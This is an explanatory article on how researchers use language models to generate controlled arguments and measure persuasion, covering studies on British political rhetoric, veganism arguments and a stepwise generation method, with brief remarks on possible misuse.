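# Language models with controlled rhetoric: how they are used to study persuasion, and how they could be misused

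## How an experiment can isolate what makes a text persuasive

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people believe, want or do. One of its oldest questions, which goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, is which ways of arguing work best. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, give researchers a new way to study it. A researcher can have an LLM argue the same case as a story or as a list of facts, and get hundreds of versions of each in an afternoon. Producing text that reliably has chosen features is called controllable generation. Researchers can show the versions to different people and measure which choices change minds. The same control would let a campaign, a company or a government mass-produce persuasive text tailored to its audiences.

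It is hard to learn what makes a text persuasive because any two texts differ in many ways at once. In an invented example, a town is deciding whether to close its centre to cars on Sundays, and a researcher shows each resident one of two arguments in favour. Argument A is 120 words long, reads like a council report, and cites a statistic that shop takings in a neighbouring town rose 8% after a similar closure. Argument B is 60 words long, sounds like a neighbour talking, and has no statistic. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support is then 58 among residents who read A and 52 among those who read B.

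The six-point difference combines the effects of the statistic (s), the extra words (w) and the formal tone (t), so the experiment establishes only that s + w + t = 6. The statistic might account for all six points, or for just one, with length adding four and tone the last. It might even have lowered the result by two points, with the extra length more than making up for the loss. Recruiting ten times as many residents would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not separate the three effects.

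Real experiments have the same problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), language models persuaded people more often than human persuaders who could earn money by succeeding. The models' messages were also much longer and had more complex sentences, so the advantage may have come from the length, the style or something else the models did.

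### What Reddit arguments could and could not show

One way to study what makes a text persuasive is to collect many real arguments and look for what the successful ones have in common. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) did this with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters reply with a delta symbol (∆) to a comment that changed their mind, so the person who was persuaded labels each success. The researchers gathered more than 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. They paired each line of argument that earned a delta with the unsuccessful one in the same discussion that had the most similar vocabulary, which kept the subject roughly constant. Then they looked for measurable features that distinguished the successful arguments from the unsuccessful ones.

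A statistical model using only the number of words in each reply picked the winning opening reply about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Winning replies also had more hedges ("it could be the case"), examples and links, but longer texts have more of almost everything, so these differences could reflect length. Tan and colleagues therefore cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Winning replies still had more links, calmer wording and a lower share of content words in common with the original post. They no longer had more hedges or examples, and the result for positive words reversed. Hedges and examples may still matter, since cutting a reply also removes part of its argument.

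The cut could not control for the writer's skill. Members who had made more attempts to change people's views had a higher success rate, but that rate did not rise as they gained experience, so they may have been better at it from the start. If good arguers also tend to add links, links will predict success whether or not they persuade anyone. The matched pairs do not rule this out, and Tan and colleagues did not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings.

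### Many texts for each feature

An experimenter can decide who reads which text, while someone studying old forum threads cannot. Random assignment makes the readers of one text similar, on average, to the readers of another, so a systematic difference between the groups must come from the texts, which may still differ in many ways.

Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023) defines a latent treatment as the abstract feature whose effect a researcher wants to know, as opposed to the particular text that carries it. Researchers can't present such a feature to readers on its own. Making an advertisement negative, for example, requires changing its words, which may change other features too. Let Z be the latent treatment and B be everything else in the text that might affect the reader. Fong and Grimmer show that the difference in average response between texts with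 Z and texts without it is the true effect of Z if B is unrelated to Z across the texts, or if B makes no difference to the response.

Their made-up example concerns campaign advertisements and voter turnout. Among advertisements that discuss policy, a negative tone lowers turnout from 50% to 39%. Among those that do not, it lowers turnout from 40% to 35%. Half of the advertisements discuss policy, so the true average effect of negativity is midway between −11 and −5, or −8 points. But suppose that only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, while two thirds of the others do. Average turnout is then 0.25 × 39 + 0.75 × 35 = 36.0% after the negative ones and ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 40 = 46.7% after the rest, a difference of −10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points arise because the negative advertisements discuss policy less often, even though people were shown advertisements at random.

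The remedy is to write many texts for each feature and let everything else vary. For the Sunday closure, the researcher could write eight arguments instead of two, covering every combination of statistic or none, long or short, and formal or chatty. Of the four arguments with the statistic, two are long and two are formal, and the same is true of the four without it. Subtracting the average effect of the arguments without the statistic from the average effect of those with it therefore cancels out length and tone, leaving s, the effect of the statistic. With eight texts, unlike with a single pair, the researcher can also test whether a statistic has more effect in a long argument than in a short one.

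Fong and Grimmer reviewed the text experiments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019 and found that 97% of the survey experiments used a single text for each condition. Their own experiment tested whether people would be more willing to support protesters in Hong Kong after learning that the United States had made a legal commitment to the territory. They wrote 100 versions of that message, varying the wording, the name of the law and how they gave its date, and mixed it with other arguments. The message raised agreement that the United States should help the protesters by 5.2 points out of 100 in December 2019, and by 2.7 in a repeat in October 2020. The dates could have caused this effect, perhaps by reminding readers of a time when American power was greater. Because only some versions included dates, Fong and Grimmer could measure the dates' influence afterwards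 and adjust for it, which changed the estimates to 4.7 and 2.5.

Researchers can leave in some of the differences that accompany a feature. For example, an argument with a statistic is naturally a little longer because the statistic takes words to state. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for consequences of the treatment, such as a negative tone, which is part of what makes an advertisement negative. Deciding which differences to remove takes judgement, and two researchers who decide differently can get different estimates from the same data.

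The Hong Kong message is a content theme, meaning what an argument is about. Themes for the Sunday closure might include shop takings, clean air or children's safety. A rhetorical feature is a property of how an argument is made, such as opening with a concession, giving an example or citing an authority. Any feature can in principle be used with any theme, but some tend to occur together, as when arguments about cost use numbers and arguments about children use anecdotes. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, wrote arguments of many rhetorical types for a dozen British political issues, but left out personal narratives and appeals to freedom because they found these too difficult to write for every issue. To attribute an effect to a feature, a researcher has to use that feature with several themes, because otherwise the theme may have caused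 the effect.

Language models can quickly write different versions of an argument, but a model told to make one more emotional may also lengthen it or alter a claim. Researchers therefore need a manipulation check, which tests whether the intended feature changed and the rest stayed the same. The choice of comparison also matters. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) compared the emotional and toned-down versions of an argument with the same third argument, then checked whether the verdict changed. The researchers avoided comparing the two versions directly because people might then answer from their opinion of whether emotion should persuade.

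In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. They turned up single features related to, for example, the civility of comments at council meetings. They warn that such steering is rarely "surgical" and probably disturbs related features too. Adjusting for these side effects is difficult because a numerical summary of the text detailed enough to capture them also reveals whether the text had the treatment, which leaves no comparable treated and untreated texts. They therefore remove the trace of the treatment from the summary first and adjust for what is left. In simulations, this brought the estimates closer to the true effect.

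### Judged persuasiveness and attitude change

The experimenter also has to choose how to measure persuasion. One option is judged persuasiveness, where readers assess the argument itself, for instance in a pairwise comparison, where they pick the more persuasive of two arguments. The other is attitude change, which is how much a person's own stated agreement shifts, usually measured in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared with a control group.

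Ratings of a text's persuasiveness can differ from its effect on people's views, because people can admire an argument without changing their minds, or prefer whichever argument supports their side. For this reason, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field since updated to October 2025, classes such ratings as a proxy.

Readers' ratings can correlate with how much their views shift and still be higher on average for the less persuasive message. Suppose three people read message A, rate it 8, 6 and 4 out of 10, and shift their views by 4, 2 and 0 points, respectively. Three others read message B, rate it 7, 5 and 3, and shift by 5, 3 and 1. Across all six people, higher ratings go with bigger shifts (the correlation is 0.83). But A has the higher average rating, 6 against 5, while B has the bigger average shift, 3 against 2.

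Researchers have to check whether the arguments people judge stronger also change positions more. Blumenau and Lauderdale tested this in a second experiment with new respondents, whose stated positions moved more in response to the arguments the first group had judged stronger. This supports relying on such judgments for short political arguments like those they tested, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for long conversations.

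Judgements remain popular partly because measuring attitude change requires many participants. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experimenter needs roughly 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two texts at the usual 5% significance threshold.

An LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts in place of people, is cheaper than either, but the evidence so far is against relying on one. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), every tested model's judgments agreed only slightly with records of what had persuaded people. The models favoured topical overlap and signs of credibility, and gave too little weight to novelty and emotional engagement. On ChangeMyView, successful replies tended to share a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post than unsuccessful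 ones did, so a judge that rewards overlap may well favour the unsuccessful replies.

### Controlling what a model writes

The simplest way to control a model's rhetoric is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The instruction often names a rhetorical strategy, a general approach such as telling stories or giving facts. Anyone can do this with any model, but the instruction leaves many other features of the text uncontrolled. A model told to use evidence will probably also write more, so an experiment that compares two instructions also compares every other difference they produce in the text.

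Prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, gives tighter control. A language model continues whatever text comes before it, including text written by someone else. If the answer begins "It is true that some shops will lose trade, but", the model has to continue from a concession. This control weakens as the text goes on, which is a reason to prefill again at each step of an argument, as a search procedure can do.

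Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a set of examples, such as a few thousand arguments that all cite an authority, until it writes that way without instructions to. Noels and colleagues describe work by Coppolillo and others, who used data from the Brexit referendum to fine-tune models to maximize engagement in polarized online communities, and found that even smaller models could be used this way. Fine-tuning is imprecise for an experiment, because the model will also pick up whatever else the examples have in common.

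Researchers can also select among several candidate outputs, which doesn't require changing the model. The researcher has the model write several drafts, scores them and keeps the best. If 30% of drafts contain the wanted feature, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks for the feature, or a reward model, which is trained to predict how well an output will do. If the scorer favours long answers, length becomes a confounder again.

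### Why results on AI persuasion vary so much

Before language models arrived, persuasion researchers already had reason to expect message design choices to have small and inconsistent effects. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and put the typical average effect of a design choice at a correlation of about 0.10, or 1% of the variation in how people respond. The probable range for a new result included negative values, so the version that is more persuasive on average may be less persuasive in the next study.

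Results on AI persuasion vary widely too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically no difference. But about 76% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. The systems studied are also old, since the literature search ended in May 2025 and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

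Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies by the model, the topic and whether people read a single message or held a conversation. None of these factors made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In this combined analysis, conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. Hölbling and colleagues warn, however, that with so many factors and so few data points, the analysis may have fitted noise. After adjustment for the other factors, for example, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the later GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

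In the seven studies they list, all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results and all the results on health come from single messages, while all the Claude results come from conversations. The model, topic and format vary together, just as the statistic, length and tone did in the two arguments about Sunday traffic. Comparing only seven whole studies can't reliably separate the effects of these factors, so researchers have to vary them deliberately within one experiment.

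## Two experiments on collections of arguments: British politics and veganism

Comparing many features in one experiment requires a large collection of arguments and a description of what each one contains. Blumenau and Lauderdale chose 14 kinds of rhetoric in advance and wrote hundreds of arguments about British politics to fit them. In *AutoPersuade*, Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) instead gathered more than a thousand arguments for veganism and used a statistical model to find the themes that distinguished the persuasive ones. In both experiments, readers compared arguments in pairs, and the researchers used versions of the same formula to turn the results into scores.

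### Fourteen kinds of rhetoric on twelve issues

Blumenau and Lauderdale built their list of features by reading debates in the House of Commons and the House of Lords, whereas *Persuasion Index* (2026) takes its features from theory. Their list covers appeals to authority, fairness, morality, common sense, history, national greatness and public opinion, as well as costs and benefits, side effects, comparisons with other countries, claims of a crisis, and metaphors. It also includes populist appeals, which side with ordinary people against elites, and ad hominem attacks, which question opponents' motives. Most of these are rhetorical features, although costs and fairness are closer to content themes.

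The researchers applied all 14 to 12 issues, among them a sugar tax, a third runway at Heathrow and the renewal of Britain's Trident nuclear weapons. They used one argument for and one against in each case, making 336 arguments (14 × 12 × 2), most of them a single sentence long. They adapted wording from parliamentary speeches where they could and wrote their own where they couldn't. On the sugar tax, the appeal to authority in favour cited the view of Public Health England, a government agency, that higher prices would reduce sugar consumption. The appeal against cited the same agency's conclusion that a tax alone would have a limited effect. One metaphor was "Big sugar has its hand on the throat of the Government", and an ad hominem argument was that the tax's supporters think other people are stupid.

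The polling company YouGov showed the arguments to 3,317 people in June 2019. Each person saw one pair of arguments on each of four randomly chosen issues, and either picked the more persuasive one or said the two were about equally persuasive. This produced 13,268 comparisons. Blumenau and Lauderdale preferred comparisons to ratings because people use rating scales differently, so one reader's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

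In half of the pairs, both arguments were on the same side. In the other half, one supported the policy and one opposed it, which is closer to a real debate but lets readers pick the side they already support. The two kinds of pair produced similar rankings of the arguments (a correlation of 0.82), but the differences between arguments were clearer in same-side pairs. A researcher with a limited budget therefore learns more from same-side pairs, even about arguments that will later be used against opposing ones.

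### Turning wins and losses into scores

An argument's share of wins is a poor measure of its strength if it happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving every argument a strength, π, and assuming that the chance of one beating another depends only on the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Suppose that 40 residents compare two arguments for the Sunday closure, A and B, and 30 of them prefer A. A's strength is then three times B's, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Only the ratio matters, so researchers can choose any scale. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of all the strengths to 1, which gives A a strength of 1.73 and B one of 0.58. On this scale, an argument's strength equals its odds of beating an average argument, which for A are 1.73 to 1, or a 63% chance.

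Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the strength instead, which is the usual Bradley–Terry score. It is 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B. A difference of 1.10 between two scores always means odds of 3 to 1.

The model can also compare arguments that no reader has seen together. If a third argument, C, beats A in 60% of comparisons, C is 1.5 times as strong as A and therefore 4.5 times as strong as B, so it should beat B in 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, of comparisons. In a real collection the results conflict, so a program searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed wins and losses most probable.

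This search fails for an argument that wins every comparison, because its estimated strength becomes infinite. Newman recommends adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that extreme strengths are unlikely. A single score per argument also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) that this also restricts reward models, which developers commonly train by applying the same formula to people's choices between two outputs of a language model.

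### Large differences within each kind of rhetoric

Blumenau and Lauderdale used a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, since readers answered "about the same" in 28% of comparisons. They were less interested in the 336 separate scores than in the 14 kinds of rhetoric, so they split each argument's score into three parts:

score = (issue and side) + (average for that kind of rhetoric) + (what is particular to this argument)

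The issue-and-side part accounts for readers' tendency to prefer arguments for positions they already hold, and it cancels out when both arguments in a pair are on the same side. The middle part is the average effect of, for example, appealing to authority, after adjusting for the issue and side. For the last part, the model also estimates how much arguments of each kind vary around their average.

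This is a multilevel model, which is useful when there is little data on each item. Each argument appeared in only about 79 comparisons, so its share of wins is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points in either direction. The model pulls each argument's estimate towards the average for its kind of rhetoric, which is based on 24 arguments and about 1,900 appearances. A simple regression produced almost identical averages (a correlation of 0.997), so they hardly depend on the choice of model.

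Appeals to authority came out strongest. Under the model, the probability that they have the highest average strength of all 14 kinds is 53%, compared with 7% if every kind had an equal chance. They were very probably stronger than appeals to common sense, history, populism or public opinion, but it is less certain (83%) that they were stronger than the runners-up, cost–benefit arguments. The evidence on the weakest kinds is much firmer. Ad hominem attacks did worst and metaphors second worst, and each of the other 12 kinds was stronger than metaphor with a probability of at least 97%. Blumenau and Lauderdale find this fairly encouraging for democracy, since readers preferred arguments with some substance to striking language without it.

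Arguments of the same kind differed in persuasiveness far more than the averages for each kind did. A comparison with other countries was among the most persuasive arguments in the collection when it supported the sugar tax, and among the weakest when it supported closing large shops on Boxing Day. The sugar tax argument was that people in Mexico and France had started to choose sugar-free alternatives once a tax came in. The Boxing Day argument was that no other country has comparable sales and that companies elsewhere are fine without them. Only the first contains much evidence that the policy works, so the quality of the reason may have mattered more than the kind of rhetoric. Metaphors and arguments about crises and side effects varied less.

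Some of this variation seems to depend on the issue, since the kinds of rhetoric that worked well in arguments for a policy also tended to work well in arguments against it (a correlation of 0.44). But most of the variation remains unexplained, and Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that knowing an argument's rhetorical type helps only a little in predicting how persuasive it will be.

Recruiting more readers would not settle the ranking either. If the scores of arguments within one kind have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 24 of them is uncertain by about 0.08 (one standard error), even if the researchers know every score exactly. They would have to write more arguments to reduce that uncertainty. Because scores vary this much within a kind, an experiment with one metaphor and one appeal to authority could easily find the metaphor stronger.

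Readers from different groups largely agreed about which arguments were strong. Scores were highly correlated between people with and without a degree (0.94) and between men and women (0.88). The correlation was lower between the youngest and oldest groups (0.66) and between Conservative and Labour voters (0.46). Blumenau and Lauderdale did not have enough data to test whether particular kinds of rhetoric work better on particular groups.

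### Was it the rhetoric?

Blumenau and Lauderdale checked whether other differences between the texts could explain the ranking. They measured seven properties of each text: its length, readability, positive words, negative words, emotional language, factual language, and whether it came from Parliament. Only length clearly mattered, with longer arguments doing better. Arguments using the two weakest kinds of rhetoric were somewhat shorter than average, but adjusting for length narrowed the gaps only slightly.

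*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalyses the same data and criticises the original model for adjusting only for the issue and the side. This is true of the main analysis, but not of the separate check on seven properties. The reanalysis feeds each argument through a language model and uses the model's internal representation of the text to adjust for other features, including ones nobody thought to measure. This is difficult because such a detailed representation also contains the rhetoric under study.

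Neither adjustment accounts for the information that an appeal to authority usually contains. Someone who reads that Public Health England expects a tax to cut sugar consumption learns a reason to support the tax, as well as who holds that view. Someone who reads about big sugar's hand on the Government's throat learns much less. Appeals to authority could therefore have done better because of the claims they report, with the expert's name adding little. The check on factual language counted words for numbers and quantities, which is too crude to separate the effect of the claim from that of the name. A better test would present the same claim with and without the agency's name.

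Blumenau and Lauderdale also acknowledge that they, or the politicians they borrowed from, may just be bad at ad hominem attacks, and that a metaphor may work better spoken than written. Each argument used only one kind of rhetoric, so the experiment can't show whether, for instance, an attack on opponents is more persuasive when combined with a populist appeal.

### From higher scores to changed positions

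In February 2020, a follow-up experiment with 6,600 new respondents tested whether the arguments people judged stronger also changed positions more. For each issue, Blumenau and Lauderdale took the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring arguments on each side, and joined two or three of these into a short paragraph. Some respondents read a strong case for the policy next to a weak case against it, and others read the reverse. Everyone then said whether they supported the policy, opposed it or were not sure.

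On the sugar tax, support was 19 percentage points higher among people who had read the strong case in favour (95% interval 13 to 24). The difference exceeded ten points on five other issues: Boxing Day opening, quotas for women on company boards, cannabis, fracking and rail nationalization. It was positive on all 12, and it tended to be larger on the issues where the first experiment had found a wider gap between strong and weak arguments. A multilevel analysis put the average at 7 points. (The appendix prints this figure with a minus sign, which must be a matter of coding, because the estimates for the individual issues all point the other way.)

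These effects are large for a few sentences, but the contrast between the groups was extreme. One group read the strongest arguments for one side and the weakest for the other, and the second group read the reverse. Improving only one side's arguments would have about half the effect, or 3.5 points on average. People answered right after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

The follow-up is better evidence for the scores of individual arguments than for the ranking of the 14 kinds of rhetoric. Blumenau and Lauderdale selected arguments by score, regardless of the rhetoric in them, and a strong paragraph could contain several kinds. They did not test whether rewriting a metaphor as an appeal to authority would change more minds.

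### Finding the themes in arguments for veganism

Saenger and colleagues wanted to know which content persuades people about one subject, rather than which rhetoric works across many, and they did not decide beforehand what to look for. They collected 1,309 short arguments for veganism, some of which GPT-4 had written or summarized. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed 1,036 valid questionnaires. In each questionnaire, they chose the more persuasive argument in each of five pairs. The researchers used these 5,180 comparisons to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each argument.

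That is only about eight comparisons per argument, a tenth of the number in the British experiment. If all 1,309 arguments were equally good, each would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning eight times in a row, so about five would have perfect records by luck. The individual scores are therefore very noisy. This is acceptable because the experiment is designed to measure themes, each of which recurs in many arguments.

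The researchers then represented the content of each argument as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings came from an OpenAI model and had 1,536 numbers each. No single number means anything to a human reader, so the researchers next had to reduce the embeddings to a few themes.

For this, Saenger and colleagues developed the SUN ("supervised semi-non-negative") topic model. It treats each argument as a mixture of themes and gives it a loading for each theme, which is the amount of that theme it contains. An argument that beans need less water than beef and are better for the heart might have a loading of 2 on wasted resources, 1 on health and 0 on everything else. The model should then reconstruct the argument's embedding by adding twice the typical pattern for resources to the pattern for health.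 It should also predict the argument's score. If each unit of resources adds 0.13 to the score and each unit of health adds 0.10, the prediction is 2 × 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.36.

Let M be the table of embeddings, with one row per argument, and Y the list of scores. W holds the loadings, B holds the pattern of each theme, and γ holds the amount that each theme adds to the score. The model looks for values of W, B and γ that make this quantity as small as possible:

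L = α × ½‖M − WB‖² + (1 − α) × ½‖Y − Wγ‖²

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the embeddings, and the second is the squared error in predicting the scores. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. When α is close to 1, the themes describe the texts well but may be unrelated to persuasion, while values close to 0 produce themes that fit the scores but may not correspond to anything a person could name. Saenger and colleagues chose 0.5, after scaling the two kinds of data so that neither would dominate.

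The model allows no negative loadings, because an argument can't contain a negative amount of a theme. This makes the themes easier to interpret. Unlike in many topic models, an argument's loadings don't have to add up to 1. If they did, adding one theme would reduce others, and it would be unclear which change had affected the reader.

The program first sorts the arguments into clusters, which gives rough loadings. It then calculates the best patterns and score effects for those loadings, improves the loadings while holding the patterns and effects fixed, and repeats both steps 100 times. Different starting points lead to different solutions, and there is no formula for identifying the right one. The researchers therefore compared solutions by how well they predicted the scores of arguments left out of the fitting. They also read arguments with high, medium and low loadings to see whether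 each theme made sense. They settled on ten themes and named them by hand.

### Which themes helped and which hurt

A model that builds its themes partly from the scores will tend to produce themes that match those scores, even where the match is due to chance. To avoid counting chance matches as effects, Saenger and colleagues had set aside 505 arguments. They computed these arguments' loadings from the embeddings alone, keeping the theme patterns fixed, and then regressed the scores on the ten loadings and the length of the argument. Each coefficient estimates how much the score rises, on average, when an argument contains one more unit of a theme and the other loadings and the length stay the same.

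| Theme | Effect on score | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient use of resources | +0.13 | Yes |
| Health benefits | +0.10 | Yes |
| Individual contributions and responsibility | +0.06 | Yes |
| Climate change and sustainability | +0.04 | No |
| Exploitation, suffering and compassion | +0.02 | No |
| Uncertainty and generalizations | −0.02 | No |
| Treatment of cows and chickens | −0.02 | No |
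| Addressing criticism and fallacies | −0.09 | Yes |
| Morals, ethics and justifications | −0.13 | Yes |
| Animal rights and speciesism | −0.18 | Yes |

Readers responded best to practical reasons and worst to claims about animal rights, which often compared the treatment of animals with historical oppression of humans. Other ethical arguments, about suffering and compassion, made no clear difference. Replying to critics of veganism lowered the score, possibly because it reminded readers of objections, though the data can't confirm that explanation.

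Length mattered more than any theme. Each additional character raised the score by 0.0052, so 100 more characters raised it about as much as four units of the resources theme. Themes and length together accounted for 26% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest is probably noise, because each argument had so few comparisons.

The model can also score an argument that nobody has read yet. The program computes the argument's embedding, finds the loadings that best reconstruct that embedding, and adds up the effects of the themes. A researcher could have GPT-4 write hundreds of arguments and keep those with the highest predicted scores, at almost no cost.

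### Three tests with new readers

Saenger and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 combine 20 of the best original arguments in pairs, which produced 760 new arguments. They also had it rewrite each of the 20 three times to emphasize the argument's main theme more. After filtering by predicted score and theme, they kept 30 combined arguments and 15 rewritten ones. They compared these with the 45 best originals and ten arguments that GPT-4 wrote when simply asked for its most persuasive case.

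In 990 comparisons by 198 people, the combined arguments won 54% of the time, the rewritten ones 52%, GPT-4's own attempts 51% and the originals 45%. The combined arguments' lead over the originals is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.5 to 15.7 points), but their lead over GPT-4's own attempts could easily be due to chance (95% interval −5.5 to 12.1 points). The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that the whole procedure improves on a one-line request to GPT-4.

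The win over the originals may also overstate the method's effect. The 45 top scorers had each been in about eight comparisons, so they must have included some average arguments that had been lucky and would tend to score lower in a new test. When 102 people compared each new argument directly with the ones it came from, the advantage disappeared: the combined arguments won 48.5% of the time and the rewritten ones 45.9%. Saenger and colleagues conclude that adding a helpful theme improves a typical argument but not one that is already among the best.

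They acknowledge that others could use the same workflow for purposes they would not endorse. A political campaign, for example, could replace the survey answers with records of who opened its emails. Judging by these results, the campaign would learn more about which subjects to raise than about how to improve its best message.

The last test addressed typical arguments. The researchers picked originals at random and had GPT-4 add more about wasted resources to 80 of them and remove it from 20 others. One hundred people then made 500 comparisons between the altered arguments and their originals. Versions with more of the theme won 69.7% of the time, and versions with less won 31.7%. GPT-4's polished style can't explain this, because GPT-4 rewrote both groups and the versions with less of the theme won less than half the time. The added length or the extra reason that the theme provides might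 still explain part of the effect.

Saenger and colleagues later found that their method of calculating loadings for new arguments had not always run to completion. With a corrected version, only 17 of the 30 combined arguments still met the original selection criteria, but the main results of all three tests held for those 17.

### What the causal estimates assume

The veganism experiment measured only which arguments people called more persuasive. Blumenau and Lauderdale showed that such judgments predicted changes in stated positions on British policies, but they may not predict whether people change what they eat. Someone may agree that beef production wastes water and still eat beef. The readers were also experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who may not resemble the people a vegan campaign wants to reach.

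The vegan study's causal estimates also need stronger assumptions than the British ones. Blumenau and Lauderdale used every kind of rhetoric on every issue and both sides, so none of the 14 kinds could score higher just by appearing mainly on easy issues. In the vegan arguments, the themes occurred together however the writers had combined them. The regression adjusts for the other nine themes and for length, but its estimates are causal only if nothing else that affects the scores varies with a theme. If writers who argued from animal rights also tended to accuse the reader, their arguments' low scores may reflect the accusation. The test with altered arguments checked this for the resources theme, but nobody has done the same for the other nine.

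The researchers also use their own judgment when they name the themes. The model produces a pattern of numbers, and they decide to call it "health benefits". An independent embedding model produced ten roughly similar themes, but the loadings of the matching pairs had correlations between 0.4 and 0.8, so some boundaries between themes would have been different with another model. Effect sizes also depend on the collection of arguments, because one unit of a theme has no natural meaning outside it. Saenger and colleagues trust the direction of their estimates more than the size.

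A method that looks for features in existing texts can only find features the writers used. If no argument for veganism opens with a concession, the SUN model can't estimate the effect of one. Topic models tend to miss such openings even when they are present, because they detect a text's subject more readily than its structure, as *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) points out. Blumenau and Lauderdale could test any feature they could write, but they wrote the arguments by hand and produced only one for each combination of rhetoric, issue and side. Testing the order of an argument's steps, or several features in combination, would take thousands of texts written to a plan.

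## Choosing the structure and theme of each step in a generated argument

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, STATe, that builds an argument in steps of a sentence or two. Before each step, a program picks a structure, meaning a rhetorical feature such as giving an example, and a content theme, such as the success of existing bans. A language model then has to write the step to match both. The program records every choice, so researchers can test afterwards which choices, in which order, are associated with stronger arguments. Two of the researchers had also worked on AutoPersuade.

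### Why repeated sampling gives near-duplicates

Someone who wants a thousand different arguments could ask a model a thousand times. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Suppose the next word is "pollution" with a probability of 80%, "cost" with 15% and "health" with 5%. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 59%, 26% and 15%. Rare words become more common, but so do mistakes, because the probabilities of every later word are flattened in the same way.

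Random draws also change an argument's wording more than its plan. A model can swap "every year" for "annually" and still make the same point about the oceans. The researchers measured this with NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers. They collected eight answers to each prompt, and a program counted how many were meaningfully different. At a temperature of 1, the model Qwen3-30B averaged 2.4. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that branches at each step of a model's reasoning but still relies on random draws, averaged 2.8.

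STATe produced 4.9 different answers by assigning them different combinations of a personality trait and an age group to write for, and an automatic quality score also rose. When the researchers instead listed the same traits and age groups in the prompt and let the model choose, they got at most 3.8 different answers. STATe produced the most varied answers with all seven models they tried.

### How the program builds an argument

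The paper's main example is the case for banning single-use plastics. The researchers wrote ten themes for it: harm to sea life, microplastics and health, the failure of recycling, climate change, available alternatives, costs to the public, the success of existing bans, the export of waste to poorer countries, industry's broken promises, and duties to future generations. They also defined ten structures, each with fixed opening words.

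| Structure | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Therefore |
| Condition | If |
| Concession and contrast | However |
| Addition | Moreover |
| Evidence and authority | Evidence shows that |
| Example | For example |
| Clarification | In other words |
| Emphasis | Importantly |
| Sequence | Next |
| Conclusion | In conclusion |

Any structure can go with any theme, which makes 100 possible actions at each step.

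The controller is the part of the program that selects which actions to try. The researchers built one version that uses a language model to propose the next action, but it can keep proposing the same few actions, which brings back the near-duplicates. They therefore preferred a reranker, a model that scores how well one text fits another. Given the argument so far and a description of one action, the reranker estimates the probability that the action is a good next step. The controller takes the highest-scoring actions after all of them have been scored. It can also end the argument early.

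In the paper's illustration, the controller picks the structure "exemplification" and the theme "success of existing bans". The program then gives the generator, the language model that writes the text, a half-written answer to continue. This contains the argument so far, a private note and the words "For example". In the note, the model is instructed to examine places such as Rwanda, Kenya and the European Union, where bans have reduced pollution. The model continues with California's ban. The program repeats this prefilling at every step. Only the structure controls the opening words, because a step can have only one opening, so the theme is conveyed in the note.

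Next, an evaluator scores each unfinished argument for persuasiveness, coherence and relevance. The researchers built a version that scores from 1 to 7, but it tended to give every good candidate a 7, which doesn't help rank them. A reranker avoids this by producing a finer score, again from the probability of a "yes".

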